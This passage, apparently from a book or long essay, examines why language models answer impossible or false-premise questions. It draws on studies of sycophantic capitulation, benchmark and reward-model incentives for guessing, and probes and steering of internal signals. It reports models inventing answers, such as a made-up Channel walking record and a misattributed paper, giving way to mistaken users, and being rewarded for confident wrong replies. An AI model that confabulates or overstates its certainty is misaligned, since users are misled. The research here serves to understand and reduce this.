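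Vigilance is also easy to confuse with stubbornness. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separated the two in seven recent models. They picked questions that a model answered the same way every time, then had a simulated user argue for a different answer. If the model had been right, the user was wrong, and the reverse. A vigilant model gives way to the user who is right and holds out against the one who is wrong. The measure of how well it tells them apart, called sensitivity, is

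d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a correct user, and F the share in which it gives way to a mistaken one. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. If one model gives way to 80 per cent of correct users and 50 per cent of mistaken ones, and another gives way to 50 and 20 per cent, both have a d′ of 0.84. The second looks more principled because it resists more bad arguments, but it is only more reluctant to change its answer, whoever is right.

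Basta and her colleagues found that only two of the seven models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-6, discriminated well. Five models gave way more readily when the user cited a source they couldn't check. Stronger wording made little difference, unlike with the health questions. The researchers also told the models to change an answer only on the basis of re-examination or checkable evidence. This mostly changed how readily the models gave way, and improved discrimination in only one.

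Users in this preprint disagreed openly after the model had answered, whereas an impossible question contains its error from the start. But the distinction applies to the "yo be real" experiment too, because an instruction to watch for nonsense can make a model object more often without making it better at telling nonsense from sensible questions. GPT-3's dismissal of the question about Harding's great-grandparents looks like an example. A fair test would measure the share of nonsense questions the model rejected and the share of sensible ones, over far more questions than anybody asked in 2022.

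### Falsehoods in passing

Minerva-7B, a small model that researchers at Sapienza University in Rome trained on Italian and English text, shows the sharpest contrast between recalling a fact and correcting a prompt that contradicts it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) chose 25 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, wrote a false version of each, and worked each falsehood into Italian prompts in five ways.

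| How the prompt conveyed the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Presupposed it | 18 |
| Said that most people agree on it | 4 |
| Attributed it to an invented source | 3 |
| Stated it as a premise | 3 |
| Suggested it in a leading question | 1 |

Minerva got the same facts right in most of the other prompts, so ignorance cannot explain most of the 18 errors. It also correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. These results are close to the separate check of knowledge that Hofstadter's claim needed. Minerva mostly passed that check but still did not correct the falsehood.

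However, the comparison changes both how the prompt conveys the falsehood and whether the question gives the model an occasion to correct it. Davide and Collovà describe the question as identical across the five versions, but it differs in their list of prompts. Nineteen of the 25 presupposing questions ask about something other than the false claim, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Only six ask for the fact itself, for instance by asking who composed Verdi's *Barber of Seville*, which is by Rossini. The other versions state or suggest the falsehood and then ask for the truth.

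The scoring relied on matching words, which may also have inflated the figure of 18. A reply that gave London's population but ignored the remark about France might count as an error. Such a reply doesn't correct the asker's mistake, but that is much less serious than inventing a record.

For impossible questions, though, the confounded version is realistic, because such questions presuppose one thing while asking about another. Someone who asks who holds the record for walking across the English Channel isn't trying to find out whether it can be walked, which is why the false premise goes unnoticed. The experiment shows that this combination misleads Minerva, but not how much of the effect comes from the presupposition and how much from the change of subject.

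Davide and Collovà also examined the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, at some point the true name was among the ten words their method ranked highest. They then removed the trace of the false name from those 25 computations, and the model gave the correct answer in 11. Removing a random component of the same size corrected none. This suggests that the false name kept the model from giving an answer it had available. The result does not show that the model recognised the premise as false, because "Paris" might come up in any computation about the capital of France.

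All of this concerns one model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far smaller than the systems behind the major chatbots. Davide and Collovà decline to generalise, even to later versions of Minerva.

### People who answer bad questions

People make similar errors. Psychologists Erickson and Mattson gave the best-known demonstration in *From words to meaning* (1981). They asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people said two, although they knew that Noah built the Ark. The error is now called the Moses illusion.

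The Moses illusion may occur because people notice the wrong name, work out what the speaker meant and politely answer that. To test this, Reder and Kusbit told people that some questions would contain a wrong name and asked them to say so when they found one (*Locus of the Moses Illusion*, 1991). People still failed to report many of the errors, which suggests that they had not noticed them. Speckmann and Unkelbach found that the illusion persisted even with large rewards for correct answers (*Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 2021).

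The Moses illusion closely resembles the Minerva results. Moses and Noah are both old men from the Bible associated with water, and the false names in Minerva's questions were similar to the true ones, such as London for Paris or Venice for Pisa. If people miss this kind of swap rather than politely ignoring it, Minerva's errors might not reflect accommodation either. The questions could have matched its memory closely enough to produce an answer. The parallel does not extend to Hofstadter's questions, because people do notice when Richard Nixon replaces Noah on the Ark, and Egypt crossing a bridge is at least as conspicuous.

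Children behave more like GPT-3. In *On asking children bizarre questions* (1980), Hughes and Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds whether milk is bigger than water and whether red is heavier than yellow. Nearly all the children answered. The usual explanation is that children assume an adult's question must make sense and look for a sensible way to interpret it. This is very similar to the view that models play along, except that children are responding to an adult's authority rather than the conventions of a quiz.

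Waterman, Blades and Spencer later noticed that the earlier questions mostly offered the child an answer to pick. Their paper *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?* (2000) compared yes-or-no questions with open ones, such as "What do feet have for breakfast?" Most children answered the yes-or-no questions, but some evidently meant their "no" as an objection, because they could say afterwards that the question was silly. Most children responded to the open questions by saying that they didn't know or didn't understand.

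A child can agree that red is heavier than yellow without making anything up, but an impossible open question requires the child to make up an answer, and most children don't. GPT-3 did when it was asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast and answered toast and fruit. ChatGPT also made up an answer when it gave Wandratsch a walking record.

The adults in the Moses experiments did not invent their answer either, since two is the right answer to the very similar question about Noah. ChatGPT's 14 hours and 51 minutes, however, is not the right answer to any question about crossing the Channel, on foot or swimming. A person who accepted the premise out of politeness but had no idea who held the record would say "I don't know". Accommodation can therefore explain why a model does not object to an impossible question, but on its own it predicts that the model will admit ignorance rather than give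 a precise time. One candidate for explaining the invented answer is post-training, in which the people who rate replies may prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know".

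## The view that training and tests reward giving an answer

Language models tend to guess when they don't know an answer, even when asked not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

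Kalai works at OpenAI, as do two of his three co-authors. The four trace such guesses to how developers train and test models. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests developers compete on give no credit for "I don't know".

### What pretraining teaches

In most text, an answer follows a question. People who write questions for a quiz, textbook or FAQ usually have the answers ready. On a forum, readers who don't know the answer mostly move on without posting "I don't know", so most replies offer an answer. A model trained to predict such text will tend to produce an answer after a question, even when it lacks the facts to answer correctly. This is an inference from how people write, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is.

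Kalai and his colleagues make a more general argument, which would hold even if the training text contained no false statements and plenty of honest admissions of ignorance. It compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, which the paper sets at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

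error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ (delta) is the difference between the share of real text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own text above it.

The proof considers the two mistakes a judge can make. If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above the cut-off, so it will sometimes write that statement. If it rejects valid statements, some share of real text lies below the cut-off, and when δ is small, so does about the same share of the text the model writes. The valid statements below the cut-off are too few and too improbable to make up much of that text, so most of it must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

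Pretraining keeps δ small. If the two shares differed much, multiplying the probabilities above the cut-off by a constant and rescaling the rest would improve the model's predictions. Training would probably have found such a simple improvement already. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large because it predicts real text badly.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent. If a model misjudges 10 per cent of statements about birthdays and its δ is zero, at least 2 × 10 − 0.5 = 19.5 per cent of what it writes about birthdays will be wrong.

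Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala had already linked the error rate to such rare facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends their result to questions and "I don't know" replies. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

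The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a model's training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. A model that imitates the text will answer questions about those missing facts as often as people did, and it will nearly always be wrong because it has no information about them.

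Kalai was still using examples of this kind in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of that lecture, reports that someone asked Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for, and one of its suggestions was "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. The words fit the letters and sound like the name of an institution, much as the time and date ChatGPT gave fitted a record.

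Even so, a finished chatbot need not invent answers. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent one. Post-training could move a model toward this behavior, so Kalai and his colleagues had to explain why it hasn't moved models further.

### How tests score "I don't know"

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an agreed method of scoring. In June 2025 Kalai and his colleagues reviewed ten influential ones, including multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real users out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems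 such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer there too.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is better on average. For example, guessing a random date for someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala says that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which destroys calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

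The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and an error would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
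|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, for instance in India's engineering entrance exam and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and his colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks, with the confidence threshold for answering stated in the instructions. They argue that adding a few separate honesty tests would not be enough, because developers would still care most about the main scores.

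The results of two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, reports their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table applies the penalty of 3 to those results.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
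| Score without a penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With the penalty, it falls far behind. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models might have abstained more often if their instructions had mentioned the penalty. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat them both, so this kind of score also needs a check that the model is still useful.

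### Objections and later work

Soon after the paper came out, meshugaas, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that gpt-5-thinking-mini's results would mean "I don't know" for more than half of all responses. "Nobody would use something that did that," the commenter wrote (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). Both models got less than a quarter of the questions behind that figure right, and most people's everyday questions are probably easier. But Parakhin at Microsoft had also found a version of Bing that kept saying "I don't know" super-boring. If customers feel the same, developers have a reason to reward guessing even if every benchmark starts to penalise errors.

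The blogger russabbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, responded to OpenAI's summary with "I don't buy it" and quoted its birthday example. One reason for doubt is that the incentive in that example is small. A model that guesses 365 birthdays at random can expect to gain one point, which would barely change its overall score. The incentive is much larger when a model is 30 or 40 per cent sure, so the scoring explains half-informed guesses better than pure invention. Training could still produce a model that invents freely if it taught a general habit of answering that carried over to questions the model knew nothing about.

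The causal link is also unproven. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They affect a model's behaviour only if developers choose models by their scores or train them on questions scored in the same way. Companies mostly don't disclose how much they do either. Most of the ten benchmarks are also too recent to have influenced GPT-3's answers in 2022, although older tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, used the same kind of scoring. The survey therefore establishes an incentive to guess, but not how much it matters. Measuring that would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they invent answers.

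*I-CALM* (2026) studies incentives for a model to abstain according to its confidence, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that penalises errors. Such training could stall, because many methods have the model write several replies to the same question and learn from the differences between their scores. If the penalty has taught the model to abstain every time, every reply scores 0, and without any differences the model gets no signal to start answering the questions it could get right.

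### What raters and reward models prefer

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from benchmarks to reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident-sounding replies, the chatbot will learn to give them.

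Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for this preference in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They first asked nine models in public use in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models included words such as "I'm certain" or "maybe" in only about 5 per cent of their answers. When the prompt asked them to express how sure they were, they used confident wording more often than doubtful wording, and 47 per cent of the confident answers were wrong.

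Zhou and her colleagues found that the ratings developers use for training are biased against expressions of uncertainty. A reward model also gave hedged statements low scores, and it scored plain statements highest, above those with an added "I'm certain". Plain statements were enough to convince most people in a trivia game with 25 participants. Nearly 90 per cent relied on an answer that began with a plain phrase, about as many as with an emphatic one. When the answer began with a hedge, about 90 per cent chose to look it up. ChatGPT's sentence about Wandratsch was a plain statement.

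Human-feedback training seems at least partly responsible. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a research review, notes that the preference for confident wording is weaker in models without such training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by adding a confidence score to otherwise identical replies. The reward models favoured the higher score even when raters had rejected the reply.

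Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including one that led a major ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others plain. A good reward model would rank the replies in this order:

plain and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ plain and wrong

All five reward models scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the right answer was hedged. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would be rewarded for dropping its hedges when it is wrong, which is when readers most need them.

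Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging without retraining the reward models. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. The models then favored plain answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had ranked incorrectly. This suggests that the models contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had masked.

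These experiments are about tone, and a hedged reply can still be a confabulation, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think Christof Wandratsch holds the record." *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more broadly that raters also mark down replies that refuse to answer or say very little, and that this teaches models to assert things by default. This is plausible, but the research it cites for raters' choices dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. An objection to the Channel question can also be plain and informative, such as "Nobody can walk across the Channel, but the swimming record is 6 hours 45 minutes." These results don't suggest that a rater who noticed the false premise would dislike that reply.

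### Scoring the Channel question

Suppose a test included the Channel question, and the answer key listed "No one has done it" as correct. Under the scoring that Kalai and his colleagues criticise, that reply would earn 1 point, and both Wandratsch's name and "I don't know" would earn 0. Their proof that abstaining is never the best choice assumes that abstentions score 0, but "No one has done it" counts as a correct answer, not an abstention. A penalty on abstention therefore can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT's reply.

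The paper's point about facts seen only once also fits the question poorly. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, but the lack of a record for walking across the sea follows from the sea being water, and the training text is full of evidence about that. The point fits questions about invented people such as Michael Batkin much better, because the honest reply is to admit ignorance, which most tests would score 0.

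The scoring does help to explain what happens after a model has accepted the false premise. If it treats the Channel question as an ordinary question about a record, it can either name somebody or admit ignorance, and its training on ordinary questions has favoured giving a name. Giving a name scores no points here, but it isn't penalised. The view that models play along doesn't explain why they give a name, since on its own it would lead us to expect "I don't know".

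Something else must explain why the model treats the question as ordinary, and the most likely explanation from training is that such questions are rare. Suppose that 5 questions in a test of 1,000 have a false premise, and a model that learns to object catches 4 of them, gaining 4 points. Suppose it also wrongly objects to 1 per cent of the 995 sound questions, and would have answered 90 per cent of those correctly. It then loses about 9 points, so it would have scored higher by never objecting. At these invented rates, objecting raises the score only when more than about 11 in every 1,000 questions have a false premise.

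Wang and her colleagues found false premises in about 13 per cent of real users' questions, a far higher share than in the test. At that share, a model with the same habit of objecting would gain 104 points per 1,000 questions and lose about 8. A model tuned to a test with hardly any false-premise questions could therefore be poorly suited to its users.

No one seems to have counted how many benchmark questions have false premises, but the formats leave little room for objections. In a multiple-choice test such as GPQA or MMLU-Pro, a model can choose only from the listed options. SWE-bench asks models to repair software and gives credit only if the repaired code passes a set of tests, so a model that correctly explained why a reported bug was not a bug would get no credit. Kalai and his colleagues come closest to this point in a short passage on questions that differ from the training text.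 They give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, and suggest that some models get it wrong because such questions are unlikely to appear in training.

False premises are rare in tests, but raters probably see many of them, if the questions they rate resemble those that users ask. Raters can miss these errors, as people often do when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and a rater who overlooks a false premise may reward a detailed answer over a correct objection. This could explain why human feedback has not taught models to catch the subtler errors. It doesn't explain well why models answer questions about fried eggs eating breakfast, because any rater would notice that false premise.

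The rarity of impossible questions doesn't by itself prevent a model from responding well to them. Models handle many requests that nobody has written before by combining things they have learned from other text. A model that has learned what bridges and countries are, and has seen people correct each other, has what it needs to object that Egypt can't cross the Golden Gate Bridge. Training on examples of false-premise questions might teach it to make such objections, while reinforcement learning for reasoning might strengthen the habit of answering if it rewards only final answers to solvable problems. Rarity could mean either that a model never learned to detect impossible questions or that it detects them but has had little reward for objecting.

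## The view that models register the problem but answer anyway

A model registers that a question is impossible if something inside the model distinguishes it from a sound question. This does not imply that the model is aware of the problem. If a model registers the problem and still answers, there should be evidence of this, perhaps in its answers to related questions or in the numbers it computes before it writes its first word.

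### Facts the models already had

When asked "How many eyes does the sun have?", one early model replied that the sun has one eye. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) doubted that such replies meant language models lacked the common sense to object. They put similar questions to five models and then asked about each premise directly. GPT-3 answered that tigers' eggs are larger than chickens' eggs, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it answered that they don't. It also chose *Faustus* over *Hamlet* "as it is a classic Chinese play", and then answered that neither play is a Chinese classic.

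Hu and colleagues say that all five models answered correctly about the premises, but in one of their own examples MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, said that tigers lay eggs. The other four models correctly said that tigers don't lay eggs and still compared the eggs.

To study this on a larger scale, they built a dataset called FalseQA. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with obviously false premises, then changed each one as little as possible to remove the false premise. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became the same request about Bill Gates. The pairing makes it harder for a model to succeed by recognising the style of a trick question.

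Before any training on FalseQA, MACAW objected to about 9 per cent of the false-premise questions in a sample the researchers read. After training on 256 pairs, it flagged 81 per cent of such questions. With all 1,187 training pairs, it flagged 89 per cent and correctly classified 87 per cent of all the questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A few hundred examples can't have taught MACAW the facts behind hundreds of new questions about other subjects. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of those facts from earlier training and only had to learn to use them. MACAW also learned to explain its objections, replying for instance that "Tigers don't lay eggs, chickens do." If it had only learned to flag unusual combinations of words, such as "Edison" and "software", much as Davis suspected of GPT-3, that alone would not have enabled it to give such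 an explanation.

GPT-3's results show why it matters to count the sound questions too. Without examples, one version flagged 98.5 per cent of the false-premise questions, but its overall accuracy was only 53.2 per cent. Half the questions were sound, so it must have flagged about 92 per cent of those as well. With four pairs of examples in the prompt, it was better at telling the two apart, flagging 91 per cent of the false-premise questions and about 39 per cent of the sound ones.

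Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find out what models know, and that ChatGPT already handled such questions well when they were writing. Their experiments also don't show whether a model registers the problem while it is answering. A model may be able to state that tigers don't lay eggs but not use that fact when comparing a tiger's eggs with a chicken's. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity as it answers.

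### What a probe measures

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, which the next layer takes as its input. This list, called the hidden state, can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The hidden states for answerable questions might average (3, 1), and those for impossible ones (3, 5). Subtracting the first average from the second gives (0, 4), an arrow that points from the answerable questions to the impossible ones. Researchers call such an arrow a direction. They can score how much a new question resembles the impossible ones by measuring how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

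A probe is a simple classifier that uses scores of this kind. Researchers fit it to hidden states from labelled questions, then test it on new questions, without changing the language model.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the prompt, and some of it may not affect the reply. To test this, researchers also change the hidden state and check whether the reply changes.

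### Answers missing from a passage

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used both methods on three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a passage and a question about it. For some questions, the passage did not contain the answer, though most of these questions had nothing wrong with them.

The researchers trained a probe on 800 examples, using the hidden state from the last layer at the first token of the reply. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model what to reply if the question had no answer. They scored both the probe and the models' replies by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unanswerable questions caught with the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable.

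The table shows the results for the smallest model, Flan-T5, on three question sets. The last row, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, shows what a program would score by calling every question unanswerable.

| F1 for spotting unanswerable questions | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, ordinary prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Replies, prompt with a hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
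| Probe, ordinary prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Probe, prompt with a hint | 89.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Calling everything unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, Flan-T5 answered most of the unanswerable questions, although the probe could identify many of them from the model's hidden states. Adding the hint greatly changed the replies but barely changed the probe's results. This suggests that the hint changed how the model used its information about which questions were unanswerable, rather than improving that information. The "yo be real" experiment suggested the same thing, but it used a handful of questions instead of thousands. The hint also lowered the three models' F1 scores on answerable questions by an average of 8.3 per cent.

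As the last row of the table shows, about 69 per cent of the test questions from Natural Questions were unanswerable, so the probe's score of 86 there is less impressive than it looks. Its score of 90 on SQuAD is better evidence because that test set was evenly balanced between answerable and unanswerable questions.

To test whether the models used this information, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from the hidden states of Flan-UL2, one of the three models, so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 on SQuAD then fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it got exactly right also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0 per cent, so the erasure did some other damage. But the model mostly got worse at spotting unanswerable questions, which suggests it had been using at least part of the information.

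Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the hidden states. When a model answered an unanswerable question, its hidden state tended to lie between those for answerable questions and those for unanswerable questions it had declined. The researchers read this as a sign of uncertainty. It also suggests that the signal that these questions were unanswerable may have been too weak to change the reply, rather than clear but unused.

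These were older models, and the task only required them to compare a question with a passage. Flan-T5 needed no knowledge of bridges or countries to detect that a paragraph lacked a date. To object to the Channel question, however, a model has to draw on what it learned in training.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I can't answer"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a model determines whether it has learned enough to answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of it from units called features, each of which becomes active in response to something a person can usually recognise, such as a mention of Texas or a request for a capital city. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others as a reply was produced, then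 tested the results by changing the activity of those features in the original model.

In a chat, Claude replied that it had no record of Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had invented. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, a part of post-training, and traced how it worked.

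In the chat, two groups of features compete over the first word of the reply. The word "sport" activates features that make Claude more likely to name a sport, while "can't answer" features make it more likely to begin "I apologize". Features that are active in any conversation between a person and the assistant switch on the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthen this group. For Batkin, nothing suppresses the default, and Claude declines.

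If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, his name activates a different set of features, which represent familiar people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so Claude can reply "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by boosting and suppressing features. When they boosted the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. Most interventions also had little effect unless they were far stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

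The same mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, who worked on the study and is less well known. The known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy but inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy question, Claude declined to answer. They think Claude recognised Karpathy's name, wrongly treated that as a sign that it could answer, and, once it had begun to answer, produced a plausible title.

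Something similar may happen with the Channel question, though Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. "English Channel" and "record" are very familiar terms, and they could suppress a default objection just as Karpathy's name did. This is more plausible because the "can't answer" features are also active when Claude corrects or questions the premise of a question. If familiar words switch those features off, they could prevent an objection as well as an "I don't know". Researchers with access to a model's internals could test this by suppressing the features for familiar terms and checking whether the model then objected to the question.

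Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not quite fit the view that models register the problem but answer anyway. In the Karpathy case, Claude recognised the wrong thing, and the features that might have stopped it from answering were suppressed. The researchers found no sign that Claude had registered its own ignorance and then ignored it. A model that answered the Channel question for the same reason might never register that people can't walk on water.

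Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They also leave open whether Claude has any deeper knowledge of what it knows or only guesses from how familiar a name is.

### Sums with no result

The most direct evidence that models register an impossible question comes from mathematics and programming. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (August 2026), Du and Hu studied questions that have no answer under formal rules. One asks for cot(−540°), which is undefined because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is zero. Models have answered 0. Another asks for the result of a line of Python that checks whether the number 1 starts with the character "1". Python can do this only with text, so the line causes an error, but models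 have answered "True".

Du and Hu assembled 800 pairs of mathematical questions and 800 pairs of programming questions. Both questions in a pair use the same operation, but only one has an answer. The answerable and impossible questions had the same average length. The researchers recorded hidden states from 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters before they had written anything. They filtered out the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another, such as topic and phrasing. They then subtracted the average of what remained for answerable questions from the average for impossible ones to get a direction for impossibility.

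Scores along this direction separated new impossible questions from new answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.939, meaning that a randomly chosen impossible question would score higher than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time. The AUROC ranged from 0.841 to 0.993 across the models and subjects. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the separation, because the same method separated hard answerable questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

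The signal was also present in models that had only been pretrained, with a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on the mathematical questions in six of them. This bears on whether the rarity of impossible questions keeps models from learning to detect them. Pretraining seems to be enough for some kind of detection, at least for formal impossibility.

### Why the signal does not stop the answer

Du and Hu argue that the signal is present but poorly connected to the behaviour it ought to trigger. They began with a mechanism that does stop a model from complying. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues had found that models refuse harmful requests largely by means of a single direction in their hidden states. Du and Hu measured how closely the impossibility direction matches it by the cosine of the angle between them:

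cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean cosine was 0.087, or an angle of about 85 degrees. Detecting an impossible question therefore does very little to activate the mechanism for refusing harmful ones.

This figure depends on the filtering step. Without filtering, the mean cosine was 0.240, and one case reached 0.781. Du and Hu attribute most of that overlap to topic, format and sentence structure, which both directions reflect.

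The low overlap is also not very surprising, because a request for bomb-making instructions and a division by zero have little in common, and a good reply to the division explains that the result is undefined instead of refusing to help. Du and Hu recognised this problem and made a more relevant comparison. Using only impossible questions, they found the direction that separated the ones a model objected to from the ones it answered. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.40 in their main comparison, so the signal is linked to the models' objections, but far from completely.

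To test whether the signal can affect a reply, they steered four models by adding the impossibility direction to the hidden states, or subtracting it, while the model was writing. If the signal can affect replies, adding it should make a model call sound questions invalid, and subtracting it should make the model answer impossible questions it had previously objected to. The table shows the share of replies that changed in this way minus the share that changed with a random direction of the same strength, in percentage points.

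| Model | Maths, direction added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | under 30 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | under 30 | under 30 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | under 30 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Some of the effects are large, so the direction does more than accompany impossible questions. But the effects are uneven: steering worked on Mistral-7B in every condition and largely failed on Qwen3-14B in mathematics. Strong steering often made the models produce garbled text before it changed their answers.

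These tests show that the direction can influence behaviour, but neither examined whether it could make a model object to an impossible question it would otherwise have answered. Du and Hu had tried that in earlier runs, where adding more of the signal did not solve the problem by itself. At the strongest settings, the models objected to more impossible questions, but in most cases their objections to sound questions rose by nearly as much. In the extreme case, an older Qwen model rejected every mathematical question it was asked.

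### How much the signal proves

The probe performed much better on some types of question than others, which its average score does not show. Du and Hu broke down the mathematical results by type for an earlier set of eight models. The probe was nearly perfect on square roots of negative numbers and division by zero, where the minus sign or the zero is visible in the question. It did much worse on questions that require working out that no answer exists. For undefined trigonometric values, such as cot(−540°), AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. For matrices that have no inverse, it fell as low as 0.55 in one model, close to chance.

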